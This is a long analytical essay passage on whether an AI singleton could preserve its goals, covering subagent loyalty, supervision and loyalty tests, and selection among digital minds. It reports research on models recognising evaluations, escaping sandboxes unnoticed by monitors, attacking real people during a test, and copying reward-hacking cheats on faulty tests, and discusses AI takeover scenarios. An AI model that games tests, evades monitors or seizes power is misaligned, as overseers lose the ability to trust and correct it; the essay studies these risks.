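The civilisation could try to protect itself by making one specific design of hedonium its permanent goal. But that design might be flawed, and a bad argument could still mislead the civilisation about how to produce more of the hedonium.

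Finnveden broadly agreed with the objection. He replied that a civilisation that wants to keep thinking about its values faces an open question about how reliable its thinking is. It could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have a variety of people and AI systems review it. His best guess was that a competent civilisation that aimed to be correct would probably succeed, at least where there is a correct answer. He was more pessimistic about one that was attached to its current views.

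Using different kinds of minds as judges would deal with flaws that only some minds have, so variety among the judges is more useful than their number. But minds that reason differently may also interpret the founders' goals differently. No amount of review could reveal an error that every available mind found convincing. Dai hopes that people will eventually understand correct reasoning well enough to build AI without such flaws, but does not know how to show that this is possible.

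### What a halt would cost

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution that feared bad arguments could halt philosophy, so that even incoherent values might last because nobody examined them. Weak AI systems could learn to recognise troublesome arguments and keep them away from stronger systems. Dai asked how anyone could build a filter that caught all the reasoning that might exploit an unknown flaw. Finnveden suggested being "unreasonably conservative", with most AI systems doing narrow jobs, a few working on technology, and none doing anything resembling ethics or philosophy. He added that this seemed like a bad idea.

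Dai also doubts that philosophy and technology can be separated, because using a new technology safely often requires answering philosophical questions. For example, an institution that could copy minds would need to know whether deleting a copy amounts to killing. Even if it banned the question, it would still have to decide whether to delete the copies.

A more cautious institution could halt technology as well and prevent nearly all social change. But stopping too early would leave it stuck on Earth, and it might never develop defences against dangers it had not yet discovered. Waiting until technological maturity would avoid most of these problems, but the institution would first have to get through the period of invention, when its goals would be most at risk.

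Dai thinks the expected loss from lock-in matters more than whether lock-in is feasible. He imagines that the only workable method might lose 99 percent of the universe's potential value. If a future with drifted goals were worth nothing to the founders, they should use that method only if their goals had less than a 1 percent chance of surviving without it. If such a future were worth something to them, the case for lock-in would be weaker still.

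A singleton built to serve people would also make its founders' moral mistakes permanent if it froze their values. A European empire that had frozen its values in 1700, for example, would have kept slavery. By its own standards, an AI that had seized power would lose nothing if it stopped asking whether its goals were good, but it could lose if it failed to learn how to achieve them.

### Would reflection bring different goals together?

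Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider it possible that every institution that thought long enough about its values would arrive at the same ones. The founders' goals would then matter much less. This might happen if moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are correct whatever anyone thinks of them, and if careful thinkers tend to discover and follow those claims. In that case, only institutions that refused to think about some questions could keep a wide range of goals.

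Evidential cooperation in large worlds might also lead institutions to act alike. If the universe contains many distant civilisations that reason in similar ways, one civilisation's decision to compromise is evidence that others will do the same. Each might then do best by acting on a blend of everyone's values, even though they could never communicate. Their behaviour would converge, but each would be compromising to further its original goal.

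Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This is a reason to doubt that AIs would converge on the same final goals as they learn. Even if there are moral truths, an AI might learn all of them without being motivated to act on them, much as a person can understand a religion's rules without feeling bound by them.

In a small experiment, models that chose their own rewards during training diverged rather than converged. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a language model with 2 billion parameters answer questions, mostly about itself or moral dilemmas, and score each answer from 0 to 9. Training reinforced the answers that scored higher. All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same 2,400 questions in the same order, yet they all ended up somewhat different. One version claimed human-like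 feelings, another became a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words.

Zhong calls this a toy project, and a small model that scores its own answers is hardly reflecting on its values. A mature AI could compare arguments, notice when chance had influenced it, and start again. Still, the experiment shows that systems that shape themselves do not necessarily reach the same result, and that small random differences early on can have large effects later.

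If reflection led to a single set of goals, a singleton that reached them might become very stable, because further thought would no longer change them. But an AI that foresaw reflection changing its goals would have the same reason to avoid it as to refuse any other change of goals, unless it already wanted to act on whatever conclusions it reached by reflecting. People living under an AI that had seized power might therefore hope in vain that it would reach better values through reflection.

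## Could its own copies and subordinates turn against it?

Even a singleton whose central goals never changed would need subagents. Running a planet takes billions of decisions a day, most of them local and many urgent, and no single mind could make them all. The subagents might be copies of the singleton, specialised systems it had built or, later on, colonies. Human rulers have also needed subordinates, and most of the dictators Sandberg studied were overthrown by members of their own inner circle. An AI might seem able to avoid this by using only copies of itself, since there would then be nobody else to betray it.

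### Why identical copies can conflict

Salib's paper-clip AI could not safely copy a goal that gave it credit only for its own paper clips. Any goal that refers to the AI holding it has the same problem. If an AI with the goal "ensure my survival" copies itself, the copy's goal is to ensure its own survival, not the original's, even if the two files are identical. A goal such as "keep the constitution in force" means the same thing for the original and the copy.

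Suppose a storm cuts the power to a data centre that runs two copies, A and B. The battery can run one copy for ten hours. Each copy can share the battery or try to seize it. Seizing it from a copy that was willing to share wastes one hour of power, and if both try to seize it, the struggle wastes six.

| | Hours for A | Hours for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A seizes, B shares | 9 | 0 | 9 |
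| A shares, B seizes | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Both seize | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose two copies, A and B, can each share running time or try to seize it. If both share, they get five hours each. If both seize, they get two each. If only one seizes, it gets nine and the other gets none. If each copy wants to maximise its own running time, it does better by seizing, whatever the other does, so they end up with two hours each instead of five. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If both copies instead want to maximise total running time, regardless of which copy gets it, each does better by sharing, whatever the other does, because the total is ten hours if both share, nine if only one does, and four if neither does.

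Selfish copies might still escape the dilemma. If A and B are identical and have the same information, they will make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are five hours each or two hours each. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality". Decision theorists still argue about whether it is sound, because A's choice doesn't cause B's. The reasoning also depends on the copies staying alike. After A has spent a year running a port and B a year guarding a prison, neither can be sure what the other will do.

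Founders who can choose an AI's goals could avoid the problem by leaving out goals that refer to the AI itself. But an AI that had seized power might be stuck with the goals it got from training. If "my survival" were one of them, it would do best to give each copy the goal of protecting the original, if it knew how.

Today's language models cooperate with their own copies in some games. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of four games, the larger models always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, both with copies of themselves and with one another. A model with 8 billion parameters nearly always defected, and every pairing of it with a larger model ended in mutual defection. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 16 models and found that most cooperated no more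 with other models than with copies of themselves.

These games are played for points, and models may cooperate less as they get better at reasoning. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models cooperated less in public goods games, where each player gains by leaving the others to fund something that benefits everyone.

### The economics of delegation

Economists study delegation as a principal–agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent whose interests differ from its own and whose actions it can't fully observe. Suppose the agent would gain *G* from a betrayal that went unnoticed and lose *L* if caught, and that the principal catches betrayals with probability *p*. Loyalty pays as long as

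pL ≥ (1 − p)G.

If betrayal has a 99 percent chance of being detected, it is worthwhile only if the gain from succeeding is more than 99 times the loss from being caught. That may be enough to stop petty theft, but a successful coup would win control of the whole singleton. The loss may also be tiny for a copy that doesn't care whether it is deleted. A singleton would do better to build agents that don't want to take over.

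A singleton could design its agents, whereas human employers have to hire people who already have their own interests. If the agents all shared one goal about the world, *G* would be zero. They could still get in each other's way if they had different information, as Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner showed in their theory of teams. For example, one copy might flood a valley to save a city, not knowing that another had just moved refugees there.

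Copies could also develop conflicting interests over time. A copy that had run hospitals for twenty years might come to care more about patients than the centre intended. It would also know things the centre did not, so if a hospital's results got worse, the centre might be unable to tell bad luck from neglect. Even a loyal copy could disobey an order because it believed the centre would change its mind if it had the same information. Two loyal copies could fight each other, each believing that a fully informed centre would agree with it.

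Specialised systems pose a different problem, because it is often easier to give them narrow goals. A mining system might aim to produce as much ore as possible, and a security system to find as many plots as possible. The two would compete for the same electricity, and the security system would do better if there were more plots. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a principal strongly rewards the work it can measure, agents shift effort away from the work it can't.

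Disloyal agents can also imitate loyal ones. In Michael Spence's model of the job market, employers can infer ability from a degree only because less able workers find it harder to get one. But a disloyal AI can easily behave loyally while it waits for an opportunity to turn against the singleton, so a long record of good conduct is weak evidence of loyalty.

### Supervisors, tests and a central interpreter

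In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that some subordinates will go wrong, so their safeguards rely on other systems to catch them. They point out that many human institutions stay quite stable even though their staff are far from sharing their goals. An institution that began with mostly loyal staff would be easier to keep stable.

One proposed safeguard is layers of supervision. For example, a research system would need approval for each idea and design from copies that had spent much less time on its subject, so their goals would be less likely to have drifted.

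The institution would also test its systems in simulated situations, with extra tests of rare but dangerous ones. For example, a system might see a colleague doing something suspicious that it should report, or hold a pivotal position during a crisis. To save money, the institution could run cheap tests first and expensive ones only where it had reason for concern. Systems would work under closer supervision in situations that were too long or costly to simulate.

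Inspecting a system's internal computation could reveal warning signs that its behaviour does not, such as an attempt to work out whether it is in a test. A supervisor might also detect that a system's goals had changed without seeing the argument that changed them, and so avoid being persuaded by it too. Nobody knows how readable the internal computation of future AI will be. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could make its AI highly transparent if it chose designs partly for that purpose and was willing to make large sacrifices.

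The original judge from the previous section also helps supervisors check loyalty. If one central interpreter decides what the institution's goal requires, supervisors can ask two fairly simple questions about each subordinate: can it predict the interpreter's rulings, and does it intend to follow them? They can check the predictions against real rulings. Checking that a subordinate has fully absorbed a complex goal would be much harder. If every region kept its own version of the goal, small differences between the versions might cause conflicts more damaging than a mistaken ruling.

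But a central interpreter is a single point of failure. Anyone who corrupted it, or the messages that carried its rulings, would control the whole singleton, and the most loyal subordinates would carry out false orders most reliably. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest having several interpreters that settle disagreements before issuing a ruling. This would protect against a fault in one interpreter, but a fault in the procedure for settling disagreements would still affect the whole singleton.

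Several independent authorities, each with its own forces, could fight a civil war over honest differences in how they interpret the same goal. Central control of interpretation seems safer on one planet, where interpreters can compare their views in seconds, but distant colonies could not consult a central interpreter in time. Subordinates could also have standing instructions to refuse a few orders whatever their source, such as an order to destroy the archive of the founders' goals.

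### When an AI suspects a test

Loyalty tests work best when the system can't tell them from real situations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines advanced models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the underlying technical report, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

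A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well only when watched. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted its performance substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

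peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a larger effect after a couple of days' work that the post itself calls very tentative. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, an added line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's barely moved, from 57 to 53 percent. The added line also hinted at what the test was measuring, so this result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

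For a singleton, the danger is a disloyal system that passes every test it recognises. Suppose 1 percent of the singleton's systems are disloyal, and these fail only the tests they do not recognise. If they recognise half of all tests, passing one test lowers the chance that a given system is disloyal from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent. If they recognise 96 percent, passing one lowers it only to about 0.96 percent. A hundred tests would catch about 98 percent of the disloyal systems if each test had an independent 4 percent chance of going unrecognised, but tests built by the same method are likely to share the same giveaways, so a system that recognises one is more likely to recognise the others.

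To turn its 96 percent into a recognition rate in this sense, AISI would also need to know how often the model suspects a test during real work. If the model is just as suspicious during real work, its suspicions don't help it distinguish tests from real work, and a disloyal system might behave well everywhere out of caution.

However, a singleton that constantly tested its systems might lead them to treat a real emergency as a drill. During an AISI security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated.

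Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that the testers should be at least as capable as the systems they test, so that they know every clue that could give a test away. A singleton that had stopped improving its AI could meet that condition, so AISI's finding is more worrying for one that has to test a smarter successor. But even equally capable testers might be unable to remove the clues they know about. For example, faking a world crisis convincingly for a system used to reading the world's sensors could take enormous resources.

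Internal inspection can reveal some of this suspicion. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) describes how Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine transcripts of Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Anthropic linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little or nothing about how that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

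Supervisors who see only actions can miss a lot. AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can do) while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. As 凤凰网 reports, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off refused in 64 percent of runs. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts it did make succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

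### How cheating spreads between copies

Copies can also lead one another to misbehave even when their interests don't conflict. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, about 16,000 of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that only a wrong answer could pass. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

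When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted each one. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent among those who saw only honest work.

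Many agents still cheated after seeing that an earlier cheat had been caught. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that even a rejected one shows them how to pass the test.

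Cheating also spread through networks of 256 copies, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network and left all submissions unlabelled. Over three rounds, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent. The share was 44 percent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent among the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, only 12 percent of agents were cheating after three rounds.

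Warnings worked much better before the cheat was officially approved. In small teams with one cheater and no labels, one warning cut the number of cheats from 61 out of 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. In a separate experiment, after a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, but 82 percent did when the record had marked it as accepted. A singleton would therefore want its honest copies to be able to object before a central check approves something, and able to suspend approvals afterwards.

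Much of the cheating habit disappeared in a fresh session. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents that stayed in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Resets would have removed most of the habit, but not the agents' susceptibility to picking it up.

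One model, Claude Opus 5.5, followed the rule in every case, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times that it could see an accepted cheat. Better design may therefore prevent this kind of spread, although Vaid notes that another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

The experiments covered only programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. No agent was trying to take power. But if a singleton's copies learned from its shared records that the centre accepted a certain kind of false report, such reports could spread to every province without any copy meaning to rebel.

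### One design or many?

Suppose a singleton has a million subagents, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning disloyal in any given year. If the risks are independent, about 1,000 will turn each year, and the roughly 999,000 that remain loyal can deal with them. If all the subagents share one design, with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a flaw that turns every one of them, the average is still 1,000 a year, but in most years none will turn, and about once in a thousand years all million will.

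Using different designs would help. With ten equally common designs and independent flaws, the chance that six or more failed in the same year would be about 2 in 10^16. But as with the archives, an AI that built all the designs might put the same flaw into each one and into the tests for them. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points to an early case of this problem, in which the models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the tools that their developers used to evaluate them.

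Variety also brings back some of the conflict that copying was supposed to remove. Different kinds of mind might interpret the same goal differently, and in the prisoner's dilemma experiments one defecting model was enough to end cooperation in every pair it joined. A singleton could limit this conflict by giving all its systems the same interpreter and varying the designs only where one system guards another. A flaw in the army, for example, would then be less likely to affect the systems that watch it. Some conflict between the army and its inspectors would be better than a fault that affected both at once.

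A flaw that gave every copy the same new goal might not cause a rebellion, because the copies would have nothing to fight about.

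## Would natural selection among digital minds break its unity?

Natural selection among copies can break up a singleton without any copy planning a rebellion. If one group of copies multiplies slightly faster than the others, its descendants will eventually make up most of the population. If their goals also differ from the singleton's, they will then have the numbers to act on those goals.

Natural selection can occur without genes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) explains the biologist Richard Lewontin's view that it occurs wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. Minds that run as software could meet all three conditions.

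Error correction can make a copy of a digital mind identical to the original, but the two diverge once they learn different things, and engineers may upgrade one of them or combine parts of it with parts of other minds. Inheritance would be more complete than in animals. Unlike a surgeon's child, a copy of a digital surgeon would already know surgery and have any change of outlook that came with the training. Rates of reproduction could differ enormously, because a copy needs only a computer to run on. Nick Bostrom suggests in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that a population of digital minds could double in days or less. Dan Hendrycks adds in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime.

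### How long a takeover would take

Suppose a lineage, meaning one mind and all its descendants, starts with a share *p* of the singleton's resources. Each year its resources grow faster than everyone else's by a fraction *s*. It will hold half of everything after

T = ln((1 − p)/p) / s years.

| Yearly growth advantage | Starting with one part in a trillion | Starting with one part in a million |
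|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2,800 years | 1,400 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 280,000 years | 140,000 years |
| 1 in a million | 28 million years | 14 million years |
| 1 in a billion | 28 billion years | 14 billion years |

How long a faster-growing lineage takes to reach half the population depends far less on its starting share than on its growth advantage. Starting a million times larger only halves the time. To keep the lineage below half for a billion years without doing anything else to stop it, a singleton would have to hold that advantage under about 1 in 36 million a year.

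But a singleton would have plenty of time to intervene. With a 1 percent advantage, the lineage takes about 1,400 years to reach one part in a million. If the world had a billion large computers, the lineage would by then be using a thousand of them, which a careful census could find. A mind that could break into other computers and double its numbers every day would be more dangerous, because it would go from one part in a trillion to half in 40 days.

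Many new variants would also die out by chance. J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a single new variant with a small advantage *s* per generation has about a 2*s* chance of becoming established, because a few accidents can wipe it out while it is rare. At a 1 percent advantage, about one variant in 50 would become established. That would delay a takeover, but over a billion years a singleton might produce far more than 50 such variants.

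### What competition might remove

Bostrom's essay challenges the view that evolution will keep producing better forms of life by describing two scenarios in which it doesn't. In the first, people copy their minds into software and then buy mental skills instead of keeping their own. They rent arithmetic from one company and language from another, and eventually pay a third to make their personal decisions. Anyone who keeps doing their own thinking is less efficient and loses out. The result could be a complex economy of mental parts in which nobody is conscious. In the second, workers are still conscious but do only dreary, repetitive work, because humour, friendship and play no longer help anyone compete.

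Free copying would make this pressure severe. As long as a digital worker could earn more than it cost to run, someone would have a reason to make another, so incomes would fall to subsistence. Settling space would not prevent this for long, because even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light gains resources only polynomially, while a freely copying population grows exponentially.

Bostrom sees only two possible remedies. One is to stop the more competitive kinds of mind from arising. He thinks this would fail because, even with perfect copying, new traits could emerge through learning, upgrades or new combinations of parts. Preventing these changes too might require a completely static society. Besides, some people alive today would happily make thousands of copies of themselves, so the competitive kind would be present from the start.

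The other remedy is to change the fitness function, the rule that determines which traits lead to more descendants. For example, a government could tax the renting of mental skills and subsidise minds that kept their own. But if only one country did this, less scrupulous countries would outgrow it, and selection would act between countries instead of within them. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it has no rivals to outgrow it.

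This is a good argument that controlling evolution requires a singleton, but it doesn't show that a singleton would succeed. Selection could also act on the tax inspectors, since they would be minds too. Bostrom accepts that a singleton would have to regulate its own population to stop internal changes from overthrowing its constitution.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a population of AI systems that design their own successors, while humans control the fitness function by deciding how much computing power each system's descendants receive. Average fitness need not rise, and can even fall to zero, because systems won't necessarily design good successors. But if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" line of successors just like itself, the population concentrates on the highest fitness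 it can reach. Faithful copying, which a singleton needs to protect its goals, therefore also helps selection, because it preserves successful variants that the next redesign might otherwise lose.

Harris finds that selection favours both capability and deception when AI systems can win resources either by being capable or by deceiving those who judge them. A singleton that gave extra computers to the provinces with the best reports might make its provinces better run but also better at deceiving it. Harris suggests allocating resources by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by anyone's judgement.

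### Would selection make AI selfish?

Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour selfish AI, by which he means AI that spreads itself with little regard for humans. An AI instructed never to break the law has fewer options than an equally capable one instructed not to get caught. The second will sometimes win business that the first cannot, and companies will copy it, even if no engineer wants a selfish AI.

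*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that selection made animals selfish because they had to compete for food and territory, whereas people choose AI systems for their usefulness. On this view, the likely result is an AI that flatters its users rather than one that wants to dominate them.

The disagreement is partly about who does the selecting. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, distinguish "breeding", in which humans choose which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem", in which AI systems reproduce without permission. The philosopher Maarten Boudry had argued that they overstated how close AI is to the ecosystem stage. They reply that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders can judge very complex systems only by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without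 explicit instructions to do so.

A singleton would largely control which digital minds were copied, as a breeder controls which animals reproduce. It would face no rival companies or armies, the main source of selection pressure in Hendrycks's account. But its own departments could still compete for computers and staff, and a department that cheated might grow at the expense of honest ones.

### Selection at the frontier of space

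Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) is a model of what happens when nobody controls the competition. Colonists land at a star, build up resources and launch probes, which Hanson calls seeds, to other stars. Whoever reaches an empty star first gets to keep it. The number of new colonies that each colony at the frontier can expect to found is

G = R/(CA),

where *R* is the resources it can spend on seeds, *C* is the cost of each seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey.

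Suppose *G* is greater than 1, so that colonies at the frontier are multiplying. Some of them could then launch a little earlier or aim a little further, accepting fewer surviving seeds in exchange for speed. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until *G* falls to 1. Colonies at the frontier then move as fast as they can without dying out, and on average only one of the seeds each colony launches succeeds. A colony that saved some of its resources for art or comfort would fall behind.

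Hanson's result assumes that colonists have varied or changeable values, that they are free to act on them, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star. A singleton that chose the values of every colonist it launched would break all three assumptions, at least at first. Hanson writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate.

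The process also needs many generations. Crossing a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in hops of ten light years takes 10,000 generations. If a rare variant had an advantage of 0.1 percent per generation, its share would grow about 22,000-fold over that span. *Space races* instead describes an expansion in which probes travel very long distances in only a few generations, which leaves selection much less time to act.

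Bostrom proposes that the singleton could delay settling distant space until it knew how to build colonists that wanted to obey its basic laws and would build only descendants that wanted the same. He argues that if its tests improved along with its technology, the chance of a defection could fall towards zero.

### Could selection favour unity?

Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that selection might hold digital minds together. The paper considers emulations, which are human brains copied into software, and defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

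Such a group could save a worker's mind at its most alert, make a fresh copy for each short job, then delete the copy. Shulman thinks this might make the worker several times as productive on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations that feared deletion would refuse to take part. In a market where wages had fallen to the cost of running a computer, even a modest gain in productivity would let a superorganism outbid these emulations for the computers they needed to live.

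Superorganisms could also take risks in war that individuals would not. Suppose two powers can each destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. People who value their own lives would be unlikely to strike. A superorganism might treat the losses as routine deletions and make new copies afterwards. Shulman adds that mutually distrustful superorganisms could enforce treaties with joint inspection teams that are regularly reset to a saved state, and that this might let them merge into a singleton.

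Evolutionary biology offers a reason to expect copies to cooperate. According to William Hamilton's rule, from 1964, a tendency to help relatives spreads when

rB > C,

where *C* is the cost to the helper, *B* is the benefit to the relative, and *r* measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings, *r* is one half. For exact copies it is 1, so any sacrifice that gives the other copies more than it costs can spread. The difficulty starts when a copy appears that no longer makes sacrifices. It still benefits from the sacrifices of the others, and so do its descendants.

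In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post replying to Shulman, Hanson observes that evolved systems share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones. The parts of a brain agree more than the members of a family, and the members of a team agree more than the people of a nation. When parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. A group that used only short-lived copies of one central mind would also lose much of what its specialists learned, since there may be no easy way to merge a thousand specialists back into one mind. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could bring most of the same benefits with fewer resources. He concludes that Shulman has shown, at most, that organisations of emulations would be somewhat larger than today's, not that one would cover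 the world.

Hanson's argument is stronger against the formation of a world-sized superorganism than against its survival. An existing singleton has no competitors, so it could tolerate the inefficiency of unity indefinitely. But that inefficiency would give its parts a reason to cheat. Suppose regular resets slow each province's growth by half a percent a year, and one province with a thousandth of all resources secretly stops resetting its staff. If provinces keep what they produce and reinvest it, that province will have as many resources as all the others combined in about 1,400 years. If the centre gives every province a fixed budget, the cheating province may do better work but will not grow any faster.

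### Why whales don't die of cancer

A large animal's body is a real example of trillions of near-identical copies that mostly stay united. Almost all of a person's roughly 30 trillion cells descend from one fertilised egg. *Cancer across the tree of life* (2015) lists five kinds of cooperation that keep a body together: cells limit their own division, die when they should, share resources, divide up the work and maintain their surroundings. A 2025 update, *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer*, adds that cells have to stay near one another.

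Cancer develops when this cooperation fails and selection takes over. Mutations make cells differ, daughter cells inherit the mutations, and the cells that divide fastest leave the most descendants. *Peto's paradox revisited* (Lynch, 2025) explains that a single rogue cell is enough to cause cancer. Yet *Trans-Scale Insights into Variability in Radiation Cancer Risk* notes that whales weigh about 1,000 times as much as people but have nowhere near 1,000 times the cancer risk. This is called Peto's paradox, because very large and long-lived animals would be expected to have many tumours.

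Biologists disagree about how much of a paradox remains. *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) found that larger species do get more cancer, and that birds and mammals evolved stronger control over cell growth as their body size changed. *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale* (Simons, 2025) replies that the increase is tiny compared with what you would expect from their number of cells. Either way, large animals have much better defences per cell than small ones.

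Animals resist cancer in different ways. *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) reports that bowhead whales, which can live for about 200 years, repair their DNA unusually well, so fewer dangerous variants arise. Elephants have 20 copies of the gene TP53, while humans have one. This gene can stop damaged cells from dividing or make them die. These defences use energy and interfere with other functions, as *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* points out, so animals do not evolve as many as possible.

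A singleton could both prevent harmful changes in its copies and stop altered copies from multiplying. The whales show that a system can grow enormously without a matching rise in the risk of internal revolt. But their defences evolved by trial and error, as whales that died young of cancer left fewer offspring. A singleton is a population of one, so it would have to work out its defences in advance, or test them in simulations and isolated provinces.

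To last a billion years, a singleton would need a risk per copy per year about five million times lower than one with the same number of copies that only had to last as long as a bowhead whale. Each whale also starts from a single cell, which discards nearly all the mutations its parents' bodies accumulated. Restarting AI systems from an archived original would similarly discard accumulated changes. A tumour usually dies with the body it kills, but a runaway lineage of AI systems might run the mines and power stations by itself and replace the singleton.

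### Can values and competition come apart?

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the adoption of farming. Early farmers were less well fed than hunter-gatherers and had more diseases, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Farming could therefore spread over most of the world even if nobody preferred it as a way of life.

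Assadi names three conditions that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a defensive advantage so great that each power can ignore the others. If each condition had an even chance of holding after the previous ones failed, there would be a 12.5 percent chance that none would hold, though Assadi does not argue for any particular figure. A singleton meets the first condition when it is founded, but competition could return if it lost control of its own population.

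Rapid invention may protect us from some of this selection pressure. Assadi suggests that technology now changes so fast that the practices best suited to one period do not have time to spread before the next begins. If invention stopped, selection could act under the same conditions for millions of years. Halting invention might therefore help a singleton avoid surprises but also give small competitive advantages much longer to build up.

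Some researchers think an agent's goals need not affect how well it competes. Paul Christiano calls this the "strategy-stealing assumption". An agent that wants to fill the galaxy with concert halls can copy every move of an agent that only wants to grow, and start building them once the competition is over. The plans for the halls would take up a negligible part of a probe's memory. If this is right, *s* is zero in the takeover formula, and selection cannot favour one set of goals over another.

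The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions this assumption in his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?* In a wasteful race, such as when two countries build up arsenals that neither wants, both would gain from an agreement to stop. Carlsmith contrasts this with competition against hypothetical "locusts", agents that value growth and consumption for their own sake. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner. Agents that wanted to use the galaxy could not copy that strategy without destroying what they wanted, and no treaty would appeal to the locusts, because they value the burning itself.

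More ordinary differences between agents could matter too, such as refusing to lie, taking time to consider whether plans are right, or having fragile humans to protect. The most important for a singleton may be the effort of keeping its goals fixed, which Carlsmith also mentions. Loyal copies must devote resources to resets, inspections and backups, while copies that do not care what their descendants want can use those resources to grow. If this lets a careless lineage grow 0.1 percentage points faster a year, it will match the loyal copies in about 28,000 years, even if it starts at a trillionth of their size. The loyal copies could not adopt the same strategy without giving up the precautions that keep them loyal.

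Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least to keep locusts from gaining power. But he worries that this control could lead to tyranny or stagnation, and that the people who imposed it might not be the ones he would choose.

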